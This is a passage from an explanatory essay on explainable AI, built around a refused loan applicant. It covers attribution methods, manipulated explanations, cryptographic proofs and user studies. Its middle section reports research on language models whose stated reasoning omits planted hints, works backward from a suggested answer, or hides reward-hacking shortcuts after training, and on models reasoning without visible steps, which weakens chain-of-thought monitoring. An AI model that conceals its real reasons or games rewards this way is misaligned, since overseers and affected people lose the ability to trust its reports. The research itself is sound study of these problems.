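All four get the weighted sum right, and none is best at everything. Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so with the same baseline they should give the same answer. They differ so much on the logical "and" that at least one of the estimates is poor.

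The benchmark also exposed a software bug. In one network, some inputs could not affect the output, yet DeepLIFT attributed much of the output to them and got an error score of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular software library, which applied one step of the calculation in the wrong place. Correcting the bug reduced the error score to zero. Users would have had little reason to suspect the attributions if nobody had known the model's rule.

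In a test on text, a language model was trained to give a fixed response whenever a certain word appeared in the prompt. Attribution methods were then scored on how well they identified that word, with 1 as the best score. The method of deleting words and observing the output scored 1.00, Shapley value sampling 0.67, LIME 0.37, KernelSHAP 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.04. When the model had learned the response less reliably, no method scored above 0.08.

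Knowing the rule does not always settle which attribution is right. For most of their tests, Lee and colleagues calculated the right answers by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero, which favours methods that work in a similar way. We know the whole loan rule, but we can still say that Ana's default lowered her score by 15 points (the rule's line about defaults), 20 (its Shapley value) or 25 (what she would gain without it). A method's failure is therefore most convincing when it credits inputs that the model never uses, since no reasonable convention would allow that.

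### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions at work. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

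The researchers then compared six methods. On a neural network trained on seven inputs from the COMPAS data, ten of the 15 possible pairs of methods tended to rank the inputs in opposite orders for several defendants. On a network that classifies news articles, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words the same rank. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored blocks of pixels, while integrated gradients and a related method had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

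Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. Ana's stable job gets +15 compared with one applicant and 0 compared with another, and both numbers are correct. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method depends on choices like the baseline and how it fills in missing inputs, and they want researchers to report these choices in a ten-item checklist. *MCIR* (2026) compares methods that define importance differently, and it explicitly does not treat agreement between them as a measure of correctness.

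A tester can separate real errors from differences of this kind by removing the possible reasons for disagreement in turn:

1. Run both methods on the same version of the model and the same stored inputs.
2. Make sure that both explain the score, or that both explain the decision.
3. Give them the same baseline and the same way of filling in missing inputs.
4. Check that both define importance in the same way.
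5. Repeat each calculation with new random samples, and then with more samples.

If the results still differ by more than the random variation, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two methods can be wrong in the same way. *XALIGN* (2026) compared two versions of SHAP with LIME on German credit data and found that they sometimes disagreed even on the direction of an effect. It sensibly treats such conflicts as something to investigate before anyone acts on a prediction.

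Explanations can also differ because the models themselves differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made matching predictions. In 35.4% of the pairs, the two models' attributions had a rank correlation below 0.5. This figure varied widely between datasets, so its margin of error is about 31 percentage points either way. Two models can reach the same decisions by different rules, so these differences need not be errors. But a bank cannot explain one model by running SHAP on another that usually agrees with it.

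The clearest sign of error is that a method gives different explanations for the same output. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same model and people, each time drawing a new sample of 100 cases as the baseline. With a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the most important input differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the usual top input ranked first about 96–97% of the time. The problem can be serious, but its size varies, so a bank would have to measure it on its own model.

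An explanation can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random sample with a small set of typical cases, the results varied much less, but the top-ranked inputs often differed from those found using all the training data. The typical cases are a different baseline, so repeated calculations give similar results for a different comparison.

Random variation can also hide real changes. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped numerical inputs into bands to see how the explanations changed. With five or more bands, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did when it was rerun without any changes, so comparing two single runs could not have shown whether the grouping had any effect.

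### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

Besides honest mistakes, the tester has to consider that Ana's bank may prefer an explanation that prevents a complaint. If SHAP gives a different main reason in 30% of runs, the bank has a 97% chance of getting at least one alternative in ten runs. It can also choose the baseline, or which of several true counterfactuals to mention.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call explanation programs "insincere-by-design". They object that these programs construct their explanations after the decision, that other explanations would fit equally well, and that the result may not give the actual reasons. The force of this criticism depends on whether anyone can check the explanation against the model, not on when the program produced it. It is fair to a surrogate that nobody has checked, but less fair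 to a sufficient reason, which a program also computes afterwards and can prove from the rule itself.

Explanations can also be deliberately deceptive. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) says researchers have shown that LIME and SHAP explanations can be manipulated to hide a model's bias. Some methods can detect such deception, but none can rule it out in general. One possible motive, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), is that making a model fairer often makes it perform worse for advantaged groups, which can discourage companies from doing it.

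An innocent-looking explanation from an interested party is therefore weak evidence unless somebody else can test it. An easy precaution is to make the bank commit to a method, baseline and number of runs before it sees any applications. This limits its choices, but outsiders still need a way to check that it kept to the plan.

### Access and records

An auditor who can only submit applications can still test counterfactuals and compare approval rates. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studied what an auditor gains from also seeing inside the model. Extra data and computing power helped more than deeper access when estimating fairness, but access was decisive for detecting manipulation, and the early layers of the network were the most useful. So a regulator may learn a lot about a bank's approval rates from outside and still be unable to tell whether its explanations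 are honest. The bank could let an auditor inspect the model in confidence, without publishing it.

Auditors also need the version of the model that the bank used for the decision. Suppose the bank raises its threshold to 45 after refusing Ana. If an auditor then enters €2,250, the new version refuses her, and the bank's statement looks false even though it was true of the old version. To prevent this, the bank has to keep each version of its model and record which one it used for each decision, along with the inputs, the threshold and any human change to the result. For an attribution, it also needs to record the baseline and the random numbers.

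A bank that keeps its own records could alter them later. It can make any change detectable by publishing a commitment, a short code that a program computes from the model. The code does not reveal the model, but the bank cannot present a different model as the one it committed to. If the bank deposits a new code with a regulator each time it updates its model, an auditor can check that the archived version is the original.

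### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Cryptography can sometimes replace the trusted auditor. With a zero-knowledge proof, as *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) explains, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ExpProof* (2025) applies this to LIME:

1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights. The model's general structure is public, and the bank either publishes the settings for LIME or commits to them too.
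2. The customer sends an application and a random number.
3. The bank returns the prediction, the explanation and a proof that it computed both as promised from the committed weights.
4. The customer's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so a bank that controlled all the randomness could keep rerunning it until it got an explanation it liked. The customer's random number helps prevent this.

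The main drawback is the amount of computation the proof takes. LIME's formula depends on the model's output for every altered copy, so the bank has to prove that each of those outputs is correct. With 500 copies, explaining one refusal means proving that 500 runs of the model and the fitting of the formula were done correctly. Each run takes more computation to prove when the model is larger. ExpProof also has to use a variant of LIME that suits this kind of proof, and the bank has to reveal what type of model it uses.

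Other proofs cover training. *ZKBoost* (2026) lets a company prove that it trained a model on a dataset it had committed to, without revealing the model or the data. It works for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, so it would suit the kind of model banks mostly use for credit. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops such proofs for large language models. These would stop a company from secretly replacing the committed weights.

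A valid proof shows that the bank followed the procedure, but not that the procedure gives a good explanation. If LIME varies Ana's income by only €100 and gives income no weight, the bank can prove that it computed this correctly, even though Ana would have got the loan if she had earned €450 more. The proof also doesn't show that the data were right, so the bank could prove that it correctly computed an explanation based on a stranger's default.

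A proof of a counterfactual would take less computation and be more useful to Ana. To show that €2,250 would have been enough, the bank would have to prove only one run of the committed model, with her other inputs unchanged. This would prove the bank's explanation directly, without a surrogate.

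## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

The explanations in earlier sections came from people or from separate programs such as SHAP, but a language model can also explain its own decisions. If Ana's bank used one to assess loan applications, an employee could ask it why it refused hers and get a clear answer within seconds. But if the model had approved her loan, it could have justified that just as convincingly, because her file contains reasons for both decisions.

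Employers already use language models to screen job applicants, and people often follow the models' recommendations. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated language models that favoured some races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time. A written reason might alert them to a bias, but only if it includes what actually influenced the recommendation.

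### Reasoning, accounts and predictions

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. For Ana's application, it might read "low income, one recent default, so refuse". The model generates its answer from all the text so far, including the application and these steps. The steps can therefore influence the answer, but the model may answer from the application without using them.

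If the employee asks for reasons after the refusal, the explanation the model writes cannot have influenced the decision. It may be true, or it may just be what lenders usually write.

The employee can also ask the model for a prediction, such as whether it would have approved the loan if Ana had earned €2,250. Anyone with access to the model can check this by rerunning it with that income, as with any counterfactual explanation. The model's written reasoning and later accounts are harder to check, because someone first has to work out what they imply about other cases.

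Language models usually generate text partly at random, so checking even a prediction takes more than one run. If the model rejects Ana's application in 27 of 30 runs but rejects the version with a different income in only 2 of 30, her income clearly made a difference. With only one run of each, the result could be due to chance.

### Planting a cue

Researchers often test explanations by planting an influence that they know about:

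1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. If the answer changes to B, check whether the explanation mentions the professor.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. In one version, they gave the model worked examples whose right answer was always (A), which made it more likely to choose (A) for the next question. Their cues reduced accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks by up to 36 percentage points. They read 426 explanations of answers that followed a cue, and only one explanation mentioned the cue.

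In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

These percentages depend heavily on the hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test with equal numbers of each would average about 48%, far from either rate. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that the location of the cue matters, for example whether it appears in the user's message or in a tool's output.

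The test is also becoming less useful, because newer models follow such hints less often. If a hint doesn't change the answer, an accurate explanation can leave it out, so the researchers learn nothing about how well the model explains its other decisions.

### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads the model to write a new argument for B, and that argument leads it to answer B. The written steps produced the answer, although they don't show what prompted them.

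*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls written reasoning sufficient if it determines the answer, necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if it captures everything in the prompt that matters to the answer. The argument for B is sufficient and necessary but not complete. An incomplete explanation can still do harm. If an applicant's name led the model to write a harsher assessment, and the assessment led to a refusal, the applicant would need to know that their name had affected the decision.

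One can test whether the steps are necessary by changing them. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The results varied with the model and the task.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) combined this approach with planted cues in 100 examples. The model switched to the suggested answer in 58 of them, gave that answer even without the cue in 37, and gave a different answer in five. Adding the cue sharply reduced the number of written steps that affected the answer, even in the 37 examples where the answer stayed the same. This suggests that the cue often replaced the reasoning rather than acting through it, so the more charitable reading does not fit many of these cases. The number of influential steps hardly changed in the five examples where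 the model did not follow the cue, but five is too few to support a conclusion.

### Names on a résumé

Planted hints are artificial, but similar omissions occur in hiring. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study of ten models, seven of which showed a significant bias against men in at least one industry. The bias stayed about the same when the researchers changed the résumés' content. Other studies have found biases in different directions, perhaps because they framed the task differently.

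That study measured only decisions, but in 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks also examined the models' stated reasons. They gave several models identical résumés under names that suggested different races and genders, along with realistic details about the employer. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of black and female candidates, but the written reasoning contained no sign that race or gender had played a part.

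A reviewer who read these explanations one at a time would probably have found nothing wrong, since each cited real qualifications or real gaps. The bias appeared only when the researchers changed the names and compared the decisions.

### Can a reader predict the next decision?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test that doesn't depend on misleading the model. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, someone who reads it should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Five other models then predicted the answer for a case that differed in at most two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

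(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose a reader correctly predicts 70 of 100 answers without explanations and 80 with them. The explanations eliminated 10 of the 30 mistakes, so the score is about 33%. The score would be 100% if the explanations eliminated every mistake, and below zero if they misled the reader into making more.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations therefore contained information about how they decided, but even the best removed only about a third of the mistakes. Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the remaining mistakes. Someone who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer could have scored 77.8%, while its explanations scored 35.6%.

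Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction. In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 responded similarly.

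The overall results do not show a general pattern of hiding bias, although that example looks like a concealed preference about gender. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled readers more often after a change in education or occupation than after a change in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is putting complicated criteria into words. Alternatively, sex and race may rarely have affected these answers, so leaving them out of an explanation would seldom mislead anyone.

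The questions came from tables of data and had only two possible answers, so the scores may not carry over to decisions based on interviews or letters. The scores are also averages, so Ana cannot use them to tell whether her own explanation is misleading. They differed by topic, with 6% for moral dilemmas and 43% for diabetes.

An explanation can score well even if it describes a poor rule. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses every request containing the word "bomb", and no others.

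### The stated method and the actual one

Even an explanation that predicts every answer may describe the wrong process. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the sum, while the other determined that its last digit was 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

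The model presumably learned the school method from text written by people, and separately learned to do the sum. Both methods give 95, so a reader who believed the explanation would still have predicted the answer correctly. The difference is harmless for many users, but an engineer who relied on the explanation to find where the model's arithmetic might fail would look in the wrong place.

The same researchers found a case where the model's written reasoning worked backwards from a suggested answer. They asked for the result of a calculation that included a cosine the model could not work out, and said they had got 4. The model wrote down a value for the cosine that led to 4 and presented it as a step in the calculation. The graph showed that it had derived this value from the suggested answer.

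Examining a model's internals does not always help explain its decisions, though. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools that translate a model's activations into descriptions or lists of concepts. An AI agent had to predict whether a change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. It predicted no better with any of the tools than when it only read the conversation. The descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. With one tool, they explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the changes that affected behaviour. The agent could not alter activations, so the result is not evidence against methods that do, such as activation patching.

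### Less need for written steps

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) estimates the effect of training directly on written reasoning. It analyses a run in which the model sometimes took shortcuts, getting a high score without doing the task properly. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

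This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, but the lesson applies to lenders too. If Ana's bank penalised its model whenever the reasoning mentioned an applicant's nationality, nationality might disappear from the reasoning but still affect the decisions.

Stronger models can also solve harder problems without writing down their steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute in December, measured how hard a maths problem models can solve this way. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular content when told to, although they struggled to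 do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures on how often models do this without instructions.

The trend seems to come with general progress. OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Developers lower perplexity on purpose because this generally makes models more capable. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and wants all leading developers to publish their figures.

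When a model cannot solve a problem without written steps, the steps must contribute to its answer, which is a good reason to take them seriously. That reason is weaker for easy problems, and it applies to fewer problems as models improve. Assessing a simple loan application probably takes less reasoning than a 40-minute maths problem. A strong model could therefore decide on Ana's loan without written reasoning, and any reasoning it did write might have no effect on the decision. To find out, the bank would have to alter the steps and see whether the decision changes.

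### What models can report about themselves

Some experiments give a more favourable picture. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to make risky choices, using examples that never described the choices as risky. When they asked about its attitude to risk, it described itself as bold. In the same year, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose between options such as loans and flats according to randomly chosen weights, such as how much natural light should count. The models could then report these weights fairly accurately, although no one had told them the values. Further training made the reports more accurate, even for choices that training had not covered. A report of such weights is close to what Ana wants, which is to know how much a default counts.

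Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested whether models can detect something happening inside them. He added the activation pattern for a concept to a model while it was running, then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The concept did not appear in the conversation, so the model could not have found it there. The ability is real but unreliable, and noticing an added concept is much simpler than tracing the causes of a decision.

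To test for self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, even when the other model was stronger. This shows that a model's own explanation contains information that the other model's explanation lacks, but not necessarily that the model observed its own reasoning. A model that strongly associates chest pain with heart disease may use that association both when it answers and when it explains its answer.

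Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The two studies tested different models on different tasks, so both results may be right. Any benefit from asking the model itself, rather than another model that has seen its behaviour, appears to be small.

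### Training on experiments

To train a model to explain itself, researchers need examples of correct explanations. Karvonen and colleagues gather evidence for these explanations by experiment. One model looks for surprising behaviour in another, suggests causes, and tests them by editing the prompt and rerunning it many times.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 runs, its explanation incorrectly gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 runs. The mistake came from the original names, which were misleading because the code does not treat "max" as a maximum.

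Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such results to train models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved considerably, even on planted hints, which were not in the training. Earlier methods brought narrower improvements. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trained models on reasoning rewritten to state whether a cue had changed the answer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, models trained this way improved by 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on more general questions.

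Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had influenced it rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model's did not improve. On other behaviour, the new explanations helped weak readers predict what the model would do, but misled strong ones. The explanations made specific, confident claims about what would have changed the answer, and these claims were often wrong.

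The bank can at least check specific claims. If the model's explanation is that €2,250 would have got Ana the loan, the bank can run that application 30 times before it sends her the letter. It can also investigate the refusal without asking the model for reasons. A full investigation using Karvonen and colleagues' method costs about one to two dollars, but it finds only causes that someone thought to test and that changing the prompt can reveal.

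## Do such explanations help the people who receive them?

A true explanation can still be useless to Ana. She may not understand it, or she may understand it and not notice that the default it mentions belongs to a stranger. "Help" can also mean several things, which researchers measure separately:

- *Prediction:* can people work out what the system will do in the next case?
- *Error detection:* do they notice when it is wrong?
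- *Reliance:* do they follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong?
- *Action:* can they choose a change that would get a different result?
- *Contesting:* do they challenge the decisions that deserve it?
- *Satisfaction:* do they like the explanation, trust the system or feel that they understand it?

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure because a questionnaire is enough. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) reviewed 90 studies. Sixty measured trust mainly with surveys, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. Reliance is harder to measure because the researcher has to know when the advice was right. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists more than 20 studies that measured how well people did a task with the system's help, but only two that measured reliance.

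### Two early warnings

In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The models made nearly the same predictions, but some used two inputs and others eight, and only some participants could see the formula. People who saw a formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them.

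In the same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

Accepting more advice can be the right choice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review that found people ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice. In the paper's own question-answering experiment, teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, while the AI misled them on 1.7%.

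### The same task with different explanations

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two kinds of global explanation in a study of 340 participants. A neural network classified wines and mushrooms from six measurements, and participants saw either a decision tree or a list of weights that imitated the network. They sometimes had to predict the network's output and sometimes had to change one measurement to switch it.

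| Task | Success with rules | Success with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for a wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Predict the output for a mushroom, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Change a wine to switch the output | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows. Neither format was better in every case. Rules worked well while people could look at them but were harder to remember, and weights suited the wines, where the measurements had simpler effects. People were also much worse at changing an output than at predicting one, partly because both explanations were surrogates for the network. Someone could follow one correctly and still miss the network's actual threshold.

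These figures probably overstate how much the explanations help. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people, almost half of everyone they recruited, for failing a simple comprehension check, but a bank cannot exclude applicants who do not understand its letters.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared more kinds of explanation on a task close to Ana's case. In the study, 288 people with little experience of lending approved or rejected eight loan applications. One group had no AI help, another saw an AI's prediction, and four more each saw the prediction with one kind of explanation: similar past cases, attributions, a rule or a counterfactual.

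None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy at the study's strict threshold of p < 0.01. Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015), followed by attributions (p = 0.035). But participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than attributions, so a bank that chose explanations by customer ratings might have dropped the most useful kind.

The gain may have come mostly from cases where the AI was wrong. Figures from a follow-up analysis seem to imply that counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a correct decision in those cases and made almost no difference when the AI was right. That would be useful to a loan officer. But Cau and Spano had not planned this comparison, and each participant judged only eight loans, so somebody should repeat the comparison before a bank relies on it.

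*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles and also found no significant difference between attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

### Better results without better judgement

Haag's meta-analysis also compared people who saw only an AI's prediction with people who also saw an explanation. Across 7,706 participants, the explanations added only a small gain on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller.

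In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers and found a similar pattern for generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation, which would put the average assisted person ahead of roughly 70% of unassisted people. But in studies that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gain over people working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison is exploratory, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

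Even a real improvement in accuracy does not show that people judge the advice better. Suppose loan officers at another bank get advice on 100 applications, and the advice is right for 80 of them. If they follow it 70% of the time, whether or not it is right, they make 62 correct decisions, 56 by following right advice and 6 by rejecting wrong advice. If they follow it 80% of the time after seeing explanations, again whether or not it is right, they make 68 correct decisions (64 + 4). Their accuracy rises by six percentage points, but they now accept 16 of the 20 mistakes instead of 14.

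*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports results that could fit this example. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, which would be a rise from 60% correct to about 63.5%, for example. The study found no sign that explanations affected people's willingness to follow right advice any differently from their willingness to follow wrong advice. It also found no measurable drop in how often people corrected the AI, so it is unclear how much harm the explanations did.

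In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of hard questions right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after then seeing its explanation. They became more confident even though the explanation had not made them more accurate. The AI's past accuracy was about 76%, so they would probably have done better by copying its answers.

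How persuasively an AI writes can also change what people do without improving their decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared four explanation conditions and found that the condition affected how often people followed the AI but not how often they were right. The most persuasive explanations seemed to put some people off.

### Choosing what to change

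A review cited in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that only 7% of papers proposing ways to compute counterfactuals tested them on users. In a pilot study with 20 online workers, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, found that people preferred the nearest option in only 64% of cases, although the usual assumption is that people want the smallest change. A model that accounted for how people weigh different changes predicted their choices 84% of the time.

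Preferences also depend on the situation. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, showed 17 people two kinds of explanation for the behaviour of automated homes. The participants preferred a plain statement of the cause when they were short of time, and a counterfactual when they wanted to fix a problem. Ana might want a one-line reason on the day of the refusal and a list of options a week later.

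Both studies were small and measured what people preferred. To find out whether advice works, a lender would have to follow refused applicants for months and see who later got a loan.

### Explanations that contain no information

Some of an explanation's effect may come simply from being given one. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had people ask to go ahead of others at a university photocopier. When the request was to copy five pages, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. For 20 pages, the empty reason did no better than no reason (24% agreed in both cases), while 42% agreed when given the real one.

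Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in software in 2019, with 30 people and a program that recommended meals. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. But the sample was small, and choosing a meal is a low-stakes decision, more like the five-page request than the 20-page one. People might read an explanation more carefully if they had been refused a loan.

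Explanations that make no sense to people can make it harder for them to judge how well a system performs. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 60 people in which this happened.

Trust is a poor way to choose between explanations. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), rules, pictures and sentences all raised trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging the content of each one. When the AI was wrong, people in that research did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least.

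### Explaining an unfavourable court ruling

In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin publicised an experiment on people's willingness to contest a decision. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

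On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it reached its recommendation. The changes are substantial, but even with an explanation, emotional trust stayed below the scale's midpoint and the intention to appeal stayed above it.

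The researchers present the results as good news for courts, on the view that people who understand a ruling can see that it was fair and avoid a hopeless appeal. But an explanation could also discourage people who have good grounds to appeal.

Suppose a court makes 100 unfavourable rulings, 20 of which contain a mistake that an appeal would correct. Without explanations, 60 people appeal, including 12 of the 20 whose rulings contain a mistake. With explanations, only 45 people appeal. If the explanations helped people recognise mistakes, the 45 might include 18 of those 20. If they just made everyone less inclined to appeal, the 45 would include about nine. The total number of appeals would fall to 45 in both cases.

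Two of the findings suggest that much of the effect came from reassurance. People cannot learn from a general description of how the AI works whether it made a mistake in their own case, yet such a description lowered their intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation did. Feeling respected also accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust, and a polite letter with no information might produce some of that feeling.

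People have a legitimate interest in being treated with respect, and a general description can give them some reason to think that a system is reliable. But the experiment had no group that received an explanation without content, so its results cannot show how much the content mattered. A better test would give some participants a sound ruling and others a ruling with a mistake they could find, such as someone else's conviction. An informative explanation should reduce appeals mainly against the sound ruling.

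Nobody in the experiment had really lost a case, and there is little evidence about people who have. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI affected people in the UK justice system whose cases it helped to handle. Existing evaluations drew mostly on the views of staff who use the tools.

### A short explanation or a complete one

A complete explanation of Ana's refusal would include the four lines of the rule, the threshold, her three inputs and the model version. "Your recent default" is much easier to read, but it leaves out her income.

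The experiments do not establish an ideal length. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants seemed to suffer from too much information. Bin Rawshan and colleagues varied the complexity of their explanations and found no significant effect, but none of their explanations used more than six inputs. Some of Cau and Spano's participants complained of too little information, and ten of those who saw attributions wanted to know where the weights came from.

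What to leave out depends on what the reader has to do.

| Recipient | Task | Most useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Find a wrong entry or decide what to change | The data on file and the changes that would have reversed the decision |
| Caseworker | Decide whether to follow the advice | How often the model is wrong in similar cases, and what it does not take into account |
| Auditor | Check claims about many decisions | The model version, the stored inputs and a way to rerun them |
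| Developer | Find and repair faults | The code, the training records and the model's internal parts |

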